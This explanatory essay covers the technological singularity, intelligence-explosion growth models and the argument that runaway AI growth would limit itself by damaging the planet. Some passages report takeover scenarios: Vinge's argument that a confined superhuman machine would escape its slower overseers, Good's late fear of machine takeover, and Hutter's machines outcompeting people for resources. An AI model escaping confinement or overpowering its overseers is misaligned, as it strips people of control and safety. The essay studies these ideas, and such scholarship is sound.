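# The Technological Singularity and the Argument That a Rapid Intelligence Explosion Would Limit Itself

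## What do "singularity" and "self-limiting" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which technical progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. In most versions, machine intelligence drives this progress. Computers become good enough at research to design better computers and programs, which then do the same. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement, whether AI does all or only part of the work of building its successors, and the rapid rise in machine intelligence that results is called an intelligence explosion. One objection is that such a violent process might wreck the planet it runs on and so stop itself. Judging this objection requires clear definitions, because people have used "singularity" to mean quite different things and because a process can stop itself in more than one way.

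### Three meanings of the singularity

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of "singularity" and found that most fall into three groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the subject, had made the same division in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each meaning, he separated a modest core claim from a much stronger one.

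Accelerating change does not require thinking machines. The core claim is that each generation of tools helps people make the next, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the near future. The strong claim adds that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict roughly when a given invention will arrive. The best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. His definition, which appears in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, describes the singularity as a future period in which change is so fast and deep that it permanently alters human life.

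The horizon meaning compares the singularity to the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the science-fiction writer describes a point where old models no longer work and "a new reality rules." People base their forecasts on experience, and human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far. Once something cleverer takes over the work, that experience no longer applies. In the strong version, the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind at least as clever could know what a superhuman mind would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict its next move would have to play at its level.

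If the strong version were true, it would rule out the argument about a wrecked planet, because that argument forecasts what happens after machines overtake people. The argument can hold only if some things, such as the heat the machines give off, stay predictable whatever the machines are thinking. Hutter (2012) allows for this in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, where he expects human onlookers to lose track of what a fast-moving machine society is doing but still be able to measure its coarse thermodynamic properties for some time.

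The intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, rests on the observation that intelligence produces technology. A technology that raises intelligence therefore creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that intelligence rises far past the human level before it meets physical limits. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this explosion as the core meaning of "singularity" and distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster without getting smarter. For example, suppose that processor speed doubles every two years of research effort and that the researchers themselves run on those processors. The first doubling then takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. Either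 explosion could happen without the other, though they would work well together.

An intelligence explosion is also different from a general economic speed-up. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) cites the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy in which software copies of human brains do the work. That economy doubles within months, although nobody in it is smarter than an existing human. The difference matters here because the burden on a planet comes from physical production, which need not rise with intelligence. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. An outward explosion needs something like an industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth of physical production once robots can build more robots and factories. An inward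 one might need rather little new industry, at least for a while.

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people mixed the three meanings together. The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. A forecaster who extends the historical curve of computer speeds to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts both the horizon school, which holds that no one can predict what happens after that point, and the explosion school, which expects progress to outpace the old curve. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, people who work on AI alignment (roughly, on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) no longer use the word "singularity" much. The confusion over its meaning may be part of the reason.

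### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Explosive" has a fairly exact meaning in this literature, and it comes from a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the machines' capability, on whatever scale the modeller chooses, and dA/dt is the rate at which A is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the pace. The exponent r sets how strongly current capability feeds back into further growth, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) starts from this equation, as do many economists who model growth.

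The value of r determines how the rate of progress changes when capability, A, doubles. With r = 0, the rate stays the same, so A rises by the same amount every year and growth is linear. With r = 1, the rate also doubles, so the percentage growth per year stays constant, as with compound interest, and growth is exponential. With r = 2, the rate quadruples, so the percentage growth per year doubles each time A doubles. Any r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, in which A reaches infinity at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity.

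Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year. For r = 2, the solution is A = 1 / (1 − 0.1t), where t is time in years. The table compares it with a linear and an exponential path with the same start.

| Years elapsed | Linear (r = 0) | Exponential (r = 1) | Hyperbolic (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.7 | 100 |
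| 10 | 2 | 2.7 | infinite |

For the first five years, an observer would have trouble telling the curves apart. By year 9, the hyperbola has reached ten times its starting value, while the exponential has reached about two and a half times. The hyperbola becomes infinite at year 10 because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, and the infinite series of doubling times adds up to exactly 10 years.

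A singularity does not require r to be as large as 2. If the initial growth rate is g, the singularity is 1 / ((r − 1)g) years away. With 10% initial growth, it arrives in year 20 if r = 1.5 and in year 100 if r = 1.1. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, make the general point that if the growth rate rises with any positive power of the growing quantity, however small, the solution becomes infinite in finite time. This applies to the equation above but not to all super-exponential growth, the broader term for growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. Ord shows that some such curves climb forever without ever becoming vertical.

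Does anyone believe in the infinity? Ord is not sure that anybody working in the field does. Sandberg likewise found few if any writers who thought infinite progress plausible, and even Kurzweil, the popular face of the singularity, found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Current physics probably forbids it, as both Chalmers and Hutter observe. (There is a harmless exception, which Ord points out. If A measures the average time between a machine's mistakes, A becomes infinite on the day the machine stops making them. The infinity there belongs to the scale and nothing strange has happened in the world.)

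People who use these equations assume the model must fail by the date at which it predicts an infinite value. Johansen and Sornette fitted a hyperbolic curve to the human population since the year 0. Read literally, the curve predicts an infinite number of people during this century, which they call impossible on a finite Earth. They take this as a sign that some change of regime has to come first. By their figures, the change had probably already begun, since population growth peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970, decades before the singular date. David Roodman drew a similar lesson from the long-run growth of world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). If past patterns continue, he expects some sort of economic explosion, which would stop short of infinity but could still be very large.

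So the fact that nothing real goes to infinity is not enough reason to dismiss the singularity, and Sandberg complains about people dismissing it on that ground. In the worked example, capability passes a thousand times its starting level at 9.99 years, less than four days before the singular date. A hyperbola that held until then and failed completely afterwards would still have described a thousandfold rise correctly. If it had failed at year 5, it would have described only one doubling, which nobody would have called an explosion. The important questions are how high the curve gets before it breaks and what breaks it.

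### Three ways a process can limit itself

The mathematics does not settle that last point. When Johansen and Sornette write that accelerating growth "contains endogenously its own limit", they mean only that it must give way to some qualitatively new behaviour, which could be quite gentle. According to Sandberg, Meyer and Vallée thought in 1975 that growth in many technologies had been hyperbolic, and they expected it to end through either "soft regulation" or a catastrophe.

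A process is self-limiting when its own growth produces the condition that ends it. An asteroid that destroyed every data centre would stop an intelligence explosion, but the explosion would not be self-limiting, because its growth did not cause the impact. Growth can end itself through saturation, a response it provokes, or collapse.

Saturation is growth that levels off near a ceiling without destroying anything. A rumour in a school spreads this way. Each pupil who has heard it tells others, so it spreads faster and faster until most of the people a pupil might tell already know. The standard equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, adds a braking term to exponential growth, where A is the growing quantity and K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, the braking term removes only 1% of the growth, so the curve looks exponential. It removes half the growth when A is half of K and all of it when A reaches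 K, which makes the curve S-shaped. Ord and Sandberg both describe how an intelligence explosion might follow such a curve, for example if better ways of thinking, or useful facts about nature, eventually ran short.

Growth can also alarm people into stopping it. A fast-spreading influenza epidemic gives people a reason to vaccinate, and vaccinating just 20% of a population can curtail the spread, according to a Physics World discussion of Vaclav Smil's work on growth. Chalmers describes something close to this in his list of "defeaters" of the singularity, things that would keep intelligent systems from using their capacity to build better ones. Two of these defeaters are disinclination, where people or machines decide against going further, and active prevention. A credible fear of harm is enough to prompt either one, even if no harm has occurred yet.

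A response takes time, and the first human-made nuclear chain reaction shows how much that can matter. Yudkowsky recounts how Enrico Fermi's team let a pile of uranium and graphite go critical in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after about fourteen doublings. The level rose that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons come out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out almost immediately, had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. Yudkowsky does not offer the pile as evidence about AI, and he cautions that a capable machine might work around whatever people put in its way, whereas uranium does not push the control rod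 back out.

Collapse, or overshoot and collapse, is growth that passes what its base can support, damages the base and then reverses. Suppose a fenced pasture can feed a hundred goats. If the herd grows slowly, it may settle near a hundred, which is saturation. If it breeds so fast that it reaches two hundred before food runs short, the goats eat the grass down to the roots, and the pasture grows back thin and may then feed only forty. Collapse differs from saturation because it lowers the limit itself. Speed might therefore be dangerous to the thing that is growing, since a fast grower can do more damage before the shortage stops it. Chalmers also counts disasters among his defeaters, but his example is a nuclear war, which could happen for reasons unconnected with AI. It would be collapse in this sense only if the growth of machine intelligence had caused it.

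The planetary-catastrophe argument is a claim about collapse and has no known founding text. In this argument, a rapid intelligence explosion would increase industry and energy use so fast that the Earth became unfit for the people, factories and power supplies on which the machines still depended. Without these, the machines could neither keep running nor improve themselves, so the damage caused by the explosion would end it.

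The word "depended" means that the explosion must ruin whatever keeps the machines going, not just the planet. It must do so before the growth levels off by itself and before anyone steps in to stop it. In Hutter's outward explosion, people soon compete with the machines for resources and lose, while the expansion continues until it has used up all the matter within reach. That would be a catastrophe for people, but the machines would only have reached saturation.

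## Where did the idea come from, and what did its authors expect?

The idea of the singularity has known authors, unlike the planetary-catastrophe argument. It developed in a fairly small number of texts, from one sentence in a mathematician's obituary in 1958 to a book Ray Kurzweil published in 2024. These writers disagreed about whether the singularity would end well, and one reversed his view late in life. A few also came close to asking whether an intelligence explosion might harm the machines themselves.

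### Von Neumann's conversation, as Ulam reported it

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who did founding work on game theory and computing, died in February 1957. In one sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

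Later writers usually credit von Neumann with the word "singularity", but it may have been Ulam's. Ulam left the sentence containing it without quotation marks, though he quoted the sentence before it as von Neumann's own. In that quoted sentence, von Neumann feared that people might lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things. Ulam mentions no thinking machines in the passage, and Vernor Vinge, who did more than anyone to spread the term, later guessed that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind.

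Both men would have known that "essential singularity" has an exact meaning in mathematics. The hyperbola in the previous section has a simpler kind of singularity, called a pole, at year 10, and its value grows without limit as that date approaches. Near an essential singularity, a function varies so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. They may have used the term loosely, but if they meant it strictly, it describes a loss of predictability better than it describes infinite growth.

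Ulam does not record whether von Neumann expected a good outcome. He mentions that after the Second World War von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that von Neumann looked at history too much as a game theorist.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good and Alan Turing discussed intelligent machines while working together to break German codes during the Second World War. People quote Good's 1965 paper, but he had written about explosive progress for years before it. In a 1959 report for IBM on perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network, he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them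 the aim of serving human beings.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how this might come about. He thought the main problem was perhaps building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, with only about a million of those in human form, so he reasoned that the step from lizard to baby should be comparatively short. A small further increase in cost would produce a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In a note, he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had developed before, but not infinitely fast.

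Good came close to describing an explosion that undermines itself, because he expected the machines to cause trouble by succeeding. They would eliminate disease, which would lead to overpopulation, and design efficient robots, which would put people out of work. The machines would have to offer political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence had created, and Good assumed that this advice could be good enough. The planetary-catastrophe argument depends on the opposite assumption, that the damage comes faster than even very capable machines can repair it.

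He also worried that rival machines might come into conflict, and he wanted only one machine in the end, under United Nations control. If the Americans and the Soviets built the first two, he expected the machines to meet, possibly by satellite, and decide to merge. He also allowed for saturation, in which machines would reach a ceiling and stay useful but uninspired. Explosive progress would then have to come from specially bred human geniuses. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

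Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. (The definition guarantees only that the machine out-designs people. It could do that and still find each successor harder to build than the last.)

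Good attached a condition to his remark about the last invention: the machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people nearly always leave this out when they quote the passage. He takes it to mean that Good doubted people would know how to control the machine without its help. The opening sentence, which people also tend to omit, makes it clearer that Good thought the machine was worth the risk in a world threatened by the arms race and other dangers.

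Good later changed his mind. In 1998, a professional society of computer engineers gave him an award and asked him for a biography. In it, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" in the first sentence of his paper should read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Barrat found a copy among papers that Good's assistant had kept, and he thinks that probably only the assistant knew of it.

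This is a forecast of catastrophe, but not of a self-limiting one. The people lose and the machines carry on.

### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vinge applied the word "singularity" to the intelligence explosion, a term Good never used for it. Vinge wrote science fiction and, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000. In a column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, partly reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He believed that this already troubled some of his fellow writers, because it prevented any realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction,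 and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling" at the subject.

Vinge then put the idea into fiction, in three stories written between 1984 and 1986 that Stewart Brand (1999) describes in *The Singularity*, an essay for the Long Now Foundation. Some characters come out of a period sealed off from time to find that everyone else has vanished from the Earth. They work out that inventions which used to take years had begun to take months and then days, before the record stopped. The empty planet might look much the same whether its people had turned into something greater or had killed themselves. In a 1985 afterword, Vinge told his readers that the real event would come within their lifetimes. That same year, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a mathematical model of such runaway progress.

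Vinge gave his fullest statement of the idea in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March of that year. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that had it. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. Interfaces might become so close that a person working with a computer counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three routes depend on better hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady pace for decades. Based on that trend, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

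Vinge explained why progress would then speed up by comparing people with other animals. Animals mostly solve new problems no faster than natural selection, which tests each answer in the world. People can test answers in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that could run such simulations much faster than people would have a similar advantage over them. In a 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, he said the closest analogy to what he called the end of the human era was the rise of humanity within the animal kingdom. The analogy leaves open whether people would survive, because humans drove some species extinct, bred others and ignored most of them.

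Vinge did not believe that alarm would stop the process. He argued that even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, each advance in automation would bring such a military and economic advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Good gave much the same reason in 1998. If they were right, an intelligence explosion would not limit itself by alarming people into stopping it, though it might still limit itself in other ways.

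He also did not think that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked his readers to imagine being confined by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. With years of subjective time to plan, the prisoner would find a way out. He added in passing that a mind like this, no better than a human one but much faster, would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At that speed, three weeks would feel like more than 50,000 years. In this case speed does limit itself, but it wears out only one mind and does not harm the world that supports it.

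He thought things could get "pretty bad". Physical extinction was possible, but he did not think it was the most frightening outcome. Minds about as capable as a human's might survive as components of larger systems, some of them only processing signals. In the best case, people would become their own successors and live about as long as the universe allowed. Even this troubled him, because a mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, and one that grew enough to avoid this might feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

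Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If nobody could automate the design work that better hardware requires, performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. This saturation, the gentlest future in the paper, would bring powerful machines and a golden age, but also an end to progress.

### Kurzweil's dates and his double exponential

Kurzweil was much more optimistic. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that machines would pass Turing's test of humanlike conversation by 2029 and that the singularity would arrive in 2045. He expected people to merge with machines by adding neural implants until most of their thinking was no longer biological. He acknowledged that engineered viruses, tiny robots and AI could get out of control, and favoured defensive technologies and limited moratoriums. But he expected machine intelligence to develop within human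 society and so to reflect its values. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates.

Kurzweil explained why his own curve never becomes infinite in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the disagreement turned on a single assumption. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Moravec assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W. Once computers do the research, new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power, so dW/dt = V. Put together, these give

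dW/dt = e^W

and W reaches infinity at a definite date.

Kurzweil assumed only that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, V = aW. If research again runs on computers, so that dW/dt = bV, the result is ordinary exponential growth. He then took account of money. The computer industry attracts more investment as its products improve, so the resources it deploys, N, grow exponentially as well, at some rate c. With N = e^(ct) and dW/dt = bNV, the growth rate of knowledge is ab·e^(ct), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential, meaning an exponential whose exponent is also an exponential:

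W = W₀ · exp[(ab/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

Suppose that knowledge, W, starts by growing at 10% a year, like the hyperbola in the previous section, and that this growth rate itself rises by about 5% a year. W is then about 3.7 times its starting value at year 10, when the hyperbola becomes infinite, 31 times at year 20, and about 350,000 times at year 40. It remains finite at every date.

Kurzweil preferred the double exponential curve because it matched what he saw in the historical record of computing, where the growth rate had itself been rising, and because it avoided the infinite knowledge that he doubted a finite world could yield. The second reason is a sound objection to infinite growth, but it doesn't show that a double exponential is right, since that curve would also eventually exceed any finite limit. Kurzweil accepted that growth in computing would meet a limit and calculated that it lay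 trillions of times beyond what the singularity required.

He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence of that time to exceed all the human intelligence of 2005 about a billionfold, not because any of his equations becomes infinite that year. After 2045, he expected intelligence to expand into space until it saturated the universe. His forecast has no stage at which growth destroys what it depends on. Factories and power stations keep up for the first forty years because he assumes that the resource term N will keep growing as it has so far.

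### Two early critics: Brand and Sterling

Doubts came early from people who liked this kind of speculation. Brand was less interested in whether the singularity would happen than in how belief in it was already affecting people. He noticed that they had begun to measure the near future in months instead of years and the distant future in years instead of decades or centuries, and that they treated anything beyond that as unknowable. Speed then becomes glamorous, and people praise what they might once have called reckless as "swift and decisive action." He feared that society would split between those close enough to the leading technologies to understand the world and those who no longer could.

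Brand offered no data, and in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom, haste had other explanations. But he identified an effect that begins well before any explosion. People who believe that the long run is beyond planning have less reason to protect the things it would need. But he also assumed that humanity would somehow dodge or finesse the singularity, partly because early warnings would lead people to build in correctives.

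Five years later, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling gave a talk in San Francisco called "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole". According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he treated the idea both as a real threat and as a fantasy that deserved harsh criticism. He called it a dated end-of-history notion, since it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. He also observed that computer networks had become much faster while water networks had not. This matters because machines need water, power and buildings, which grow at their own pace.

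His main complaint was about the "magic term 'intelligence'". He argued that if nobody defines it, it is easy to divide by zero and reach infinite speed. The joke is almost literally correct, because the infinity can come from the scale, as with Ord's machine that stops making mistakes. For example, a machine whose capability doubles every year for ever could also be scored on a different scale, as 1 divided by (10 − d), where d is the number of doublings so far. Its score would be 0.1 at the start, 0.2 after five years and 1 after nine, and would become infinite after ten. A claim that intelligence will "explode" therefore means little until someone names the scale. The objection is weaker against claims about power stations or heat, which are measured in physical units.

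Sterling also thought the singularity had no business model and felt like a leftover from the dot-com bubble. That criticism is now outdated, since companies earn a great deal by selling AI.

He looked for earlier events of the same kind and named the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. The bomb arrived suddenly and seemed to open a new era, but in his telling it then became just another of the world's tools and problems. If real singularities came, he expected them to be similarly messy, with several happening on different schedules and people finding most of their new lives banal. But he worried enough about what he called the industrialisation of human cognition to suggest ways of stopping a runaway technology.

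### The "most likely non-catastrophic outcome"

In his notes for a talk about the singularity not happening, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still called it "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". Taken literally, this makes the singularity likelier than any other non-catastrophic future, but a catastrophe could be likelier still. The phrase also treats catastrophe as the alternative to a singularity. A nuclear war, for example, would prevent one. In the planetary-catastrophe argument, by contrast, the early part of the explosion causes the catastrophe.

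Vinge did not consistently keep the two apart, so the 2007 phrase is a poor guide to his whole view. He had listed extinction among the possible results in 1993. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) used almost the same phrase and immediately added that the singularity itself could be catastrophic. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which the whole transition takes perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning. He was hopeful about a "soft takeoff" lasting years, but he thought a hard one would resemble an earthquake or a literal explosion, and that people might have no chance to plan for it. He described the danger to people but did not ask what a hard takeoff would do to the machines' own supplies.

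Most of the 2007 talk concerns futures in which machines never surpass people. Vinge called the start of such a future the Age of Failed Dreams. In this period, software projects that try to use increasingly powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly. Customers stop wanting better hardware because nobody can exploit it, and manufacturers slow down. Research in materials science then stagnates, partly because it depended on new generations of computers. Progress in computing stops, even though there may be no physical barrier in sight. In 2005 Vinge had offered a mock law to describe this, in which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount to the effectiveness of software.

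He sketched three long-term paths from there. One was a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, which he thought could kill off civilisation when environmental stress made it worse. Another was a golden age with a smaller and richer population. In the third, the Wheel of Time, civilisation repeatedly falls or staggers, because nature is dynamic and "our own technology can cause terrible destruction", and then recovers. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen*, a summary of the talk, reports that he considered the Wheel the most probable path. In his notes, he says only that it is much more plausible than the golden age.

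The Wheel of Time scenario is the closest he came to describing overshoot and collapse, but it is set in a world without superhuman machines. People cause the disasters with technology they built themselves. He admitted that almost nothing is known about how deep such cycles would go or how long they would last, except that the worst could probably kill everyone on Earth.

His remedy was self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, so that one disaster could not end everything. He thought they would probably matter in singularity futures too, and did not propose them as a way of avoiding the singularity. The same remedy would work for machines. A machine civilisation with factories and power supplies elsewhere in the solar system could survive the loss of Earth, so the planetary-catastrophe argument holds only if the damage comes before the machines can leave.

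### Which dates have passed?

Several of these writers gave dates, so readers can check their predictions. The predictions in the first six rows of the table were due by the end of 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962: his best guess for the explosion | 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine more probable than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
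| Kurzweil, 2005: a supercomputer matches the brain's raw capacity | 2010 | About a year late on his own estimate |
| Kurzweil, 2005: $1,000 buys the same capacity | About 2020 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence in thirty years | 2023 | Did not happen, though his outer limit is 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: brain scans help produce an effective model of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Did not happen |
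| Kurzweil, 2005: machines pass the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Enthusiasts' consensus in 1999, according to Brand | About 2035 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |

Kurzweil put the brain's capacity at 10^16 calculations a second, a figure Japan's K computer passed in late 2011. His forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing by about 2020 was much less accurate. A good graphics card that sold for about $700 that year managed some 3 × 10^13 ordinary calculations a second, so even $1,000 worth of that hardware would have been a few hundred times too slow. Machines have become far more capable since then without the brain scans he was counting on, mostly because engineers trained large neural networks on text and other data.

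Good predicted the method more accurately than the timing. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, at a time when hardly anyone could build a useful network. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, but none yet clearly meets his definition of ultraintelligence or Vinge's 2007 standard of surpassing people in every intellectual and creative dimension.

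The missed forecasts are weak evidence against an explosion. Someone who is wrong about when a process will start may still be right about how it works, and Good's 1965 forecast claimed only better than even odds. The misses do count against predicting a date from a hardware trend, as Vinge and Kurzweil both did. Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023, but he also said he would be surprised if it happened after 2030, and that date has not yet passed. The best-known date, 13 November 2026, comes from the 1960 "doomsday equation", which describes human population rather than machine intelligence.

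## Could machine intelligence grow explosively, and is it doing so?

Economists who have modeled Good's argument are less certain than he was that machines able to design better machines would cause an intelligence explosion. In their models, an explosion occurs only if machines get better at research faster than the research gets harder. Nobody could test this while people did all the research. AI systems now do a good deal of it, and researchers have begun to estimate how strongly improvements in AI speed up further improvements.

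### Chalmers's argument in premises

Chalmers split Good's paragraph into separate claims, which a sceptic can doubt one at a time. In his terms, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
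2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Every premise assumes that none of Chalmers's defeaters occurs. "Before long" can mean centuries and "soon after" can mean decades, so someone could accept the whole argument without expecting growth fast enough to call an explosion.

The second premise fails if engineers reach the human level by a method that cannot take them further, such as copying a human brain in software without understanding it well enough to improve it. But the argument depends most on the third premise, which Chalmers supports with what he calls the proportionality thesis. This thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

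Suppose each machine is 10% more capable than its designer. If the thesis holds, the gains compound, and capability rises about 117-fold after fifty generations. If instead each gain is only nine-tenths the size of the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), the machines keep improving forever but never exceed about 2.7 times their starting capability. Machines become better designers than people in both cases, but capability grows explosively only in the first.

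Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their abilities was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still to be made, so it cannot show that the proportion holds after many rounds of improvement. He adds that Chalmers switches from intelligence to a talent for designing computers, which many people more intelligent than Turing may have lacked. Chalmers could fix that by referring to design ability throughout. The objection about the single observation is harder to answer, and it also applies to more recent evidence.

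### Solomonoff's four years

A reason for expecting something much faster than decades came from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He listed six milestones, from a general theory of problem solving to machines far more capable than any one person, and his dates for self-improving AI run from 1991 to 2045. What later writers took from him is the speed explosion, in which the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

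2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

The machines' speed passes every finite value within four years. This calculation assumes that they work at their old speed until a whole new generation is ready. If they could install each small improvement as they found it, the first doubling would take about 1.4 years, and their speed would pass every finite value within about 2.9 years.

Ord observes that Solomonoff had already made the assumption on which the recent economic models depend, that the supply of research labour grows with whatever the researchers are improving. Without it, the remaining assumptions give ordinary exponential growth.

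Hardware is the weak point, because the tenth doubling would have to take less than a day and a half, and nobody can design, manufacture and install a generation of chips in that time. Most recent work therefore concerns software, which a company can improve and put back into use almost immediately on the computers it already has.

### Crowded researchers and harder ideas

The usual equation for software progress comes from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995:

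dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the quality of the software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is there because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its rate of discovery. The exponent β reflects how ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A each year, so the percentage growth of A halves every time A doubles.

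With human researchers, L depends on how many people a company can hire. Once AI does the research, it depends on the software. A fixed stock of computers, C, running software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

which is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, and slower than exponential if it is smaller. Economists often state the same threshold as a ratio, λ/β, which they call the returns to research. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1.

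*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case above the threshold. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did founding work on neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. The paper averages estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 from the history of three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. It starts with software that doubles in quality every 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for AI training efficiency.

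The second column below uses those figures. The third uses λ = 0.8 and β = 1.1, which give a ratio of 0.73, the bottom of the plausible range for one of the three areas.

| Doubling | Months, above the threshold | Months, below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 23.8 |
| All nine together | 17 | 107 |

Above the threshold, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's rate takes five weeks. Below it, progress slows but does not stop, and the software still becomes 512 times as good in about nine years.

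The trend in the accelerating column can't continue for long, because its doubling times add up to about 19 months, at which point the equation's result becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues accept that the ratio must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits, but they don't know how much improvement is possible before then.

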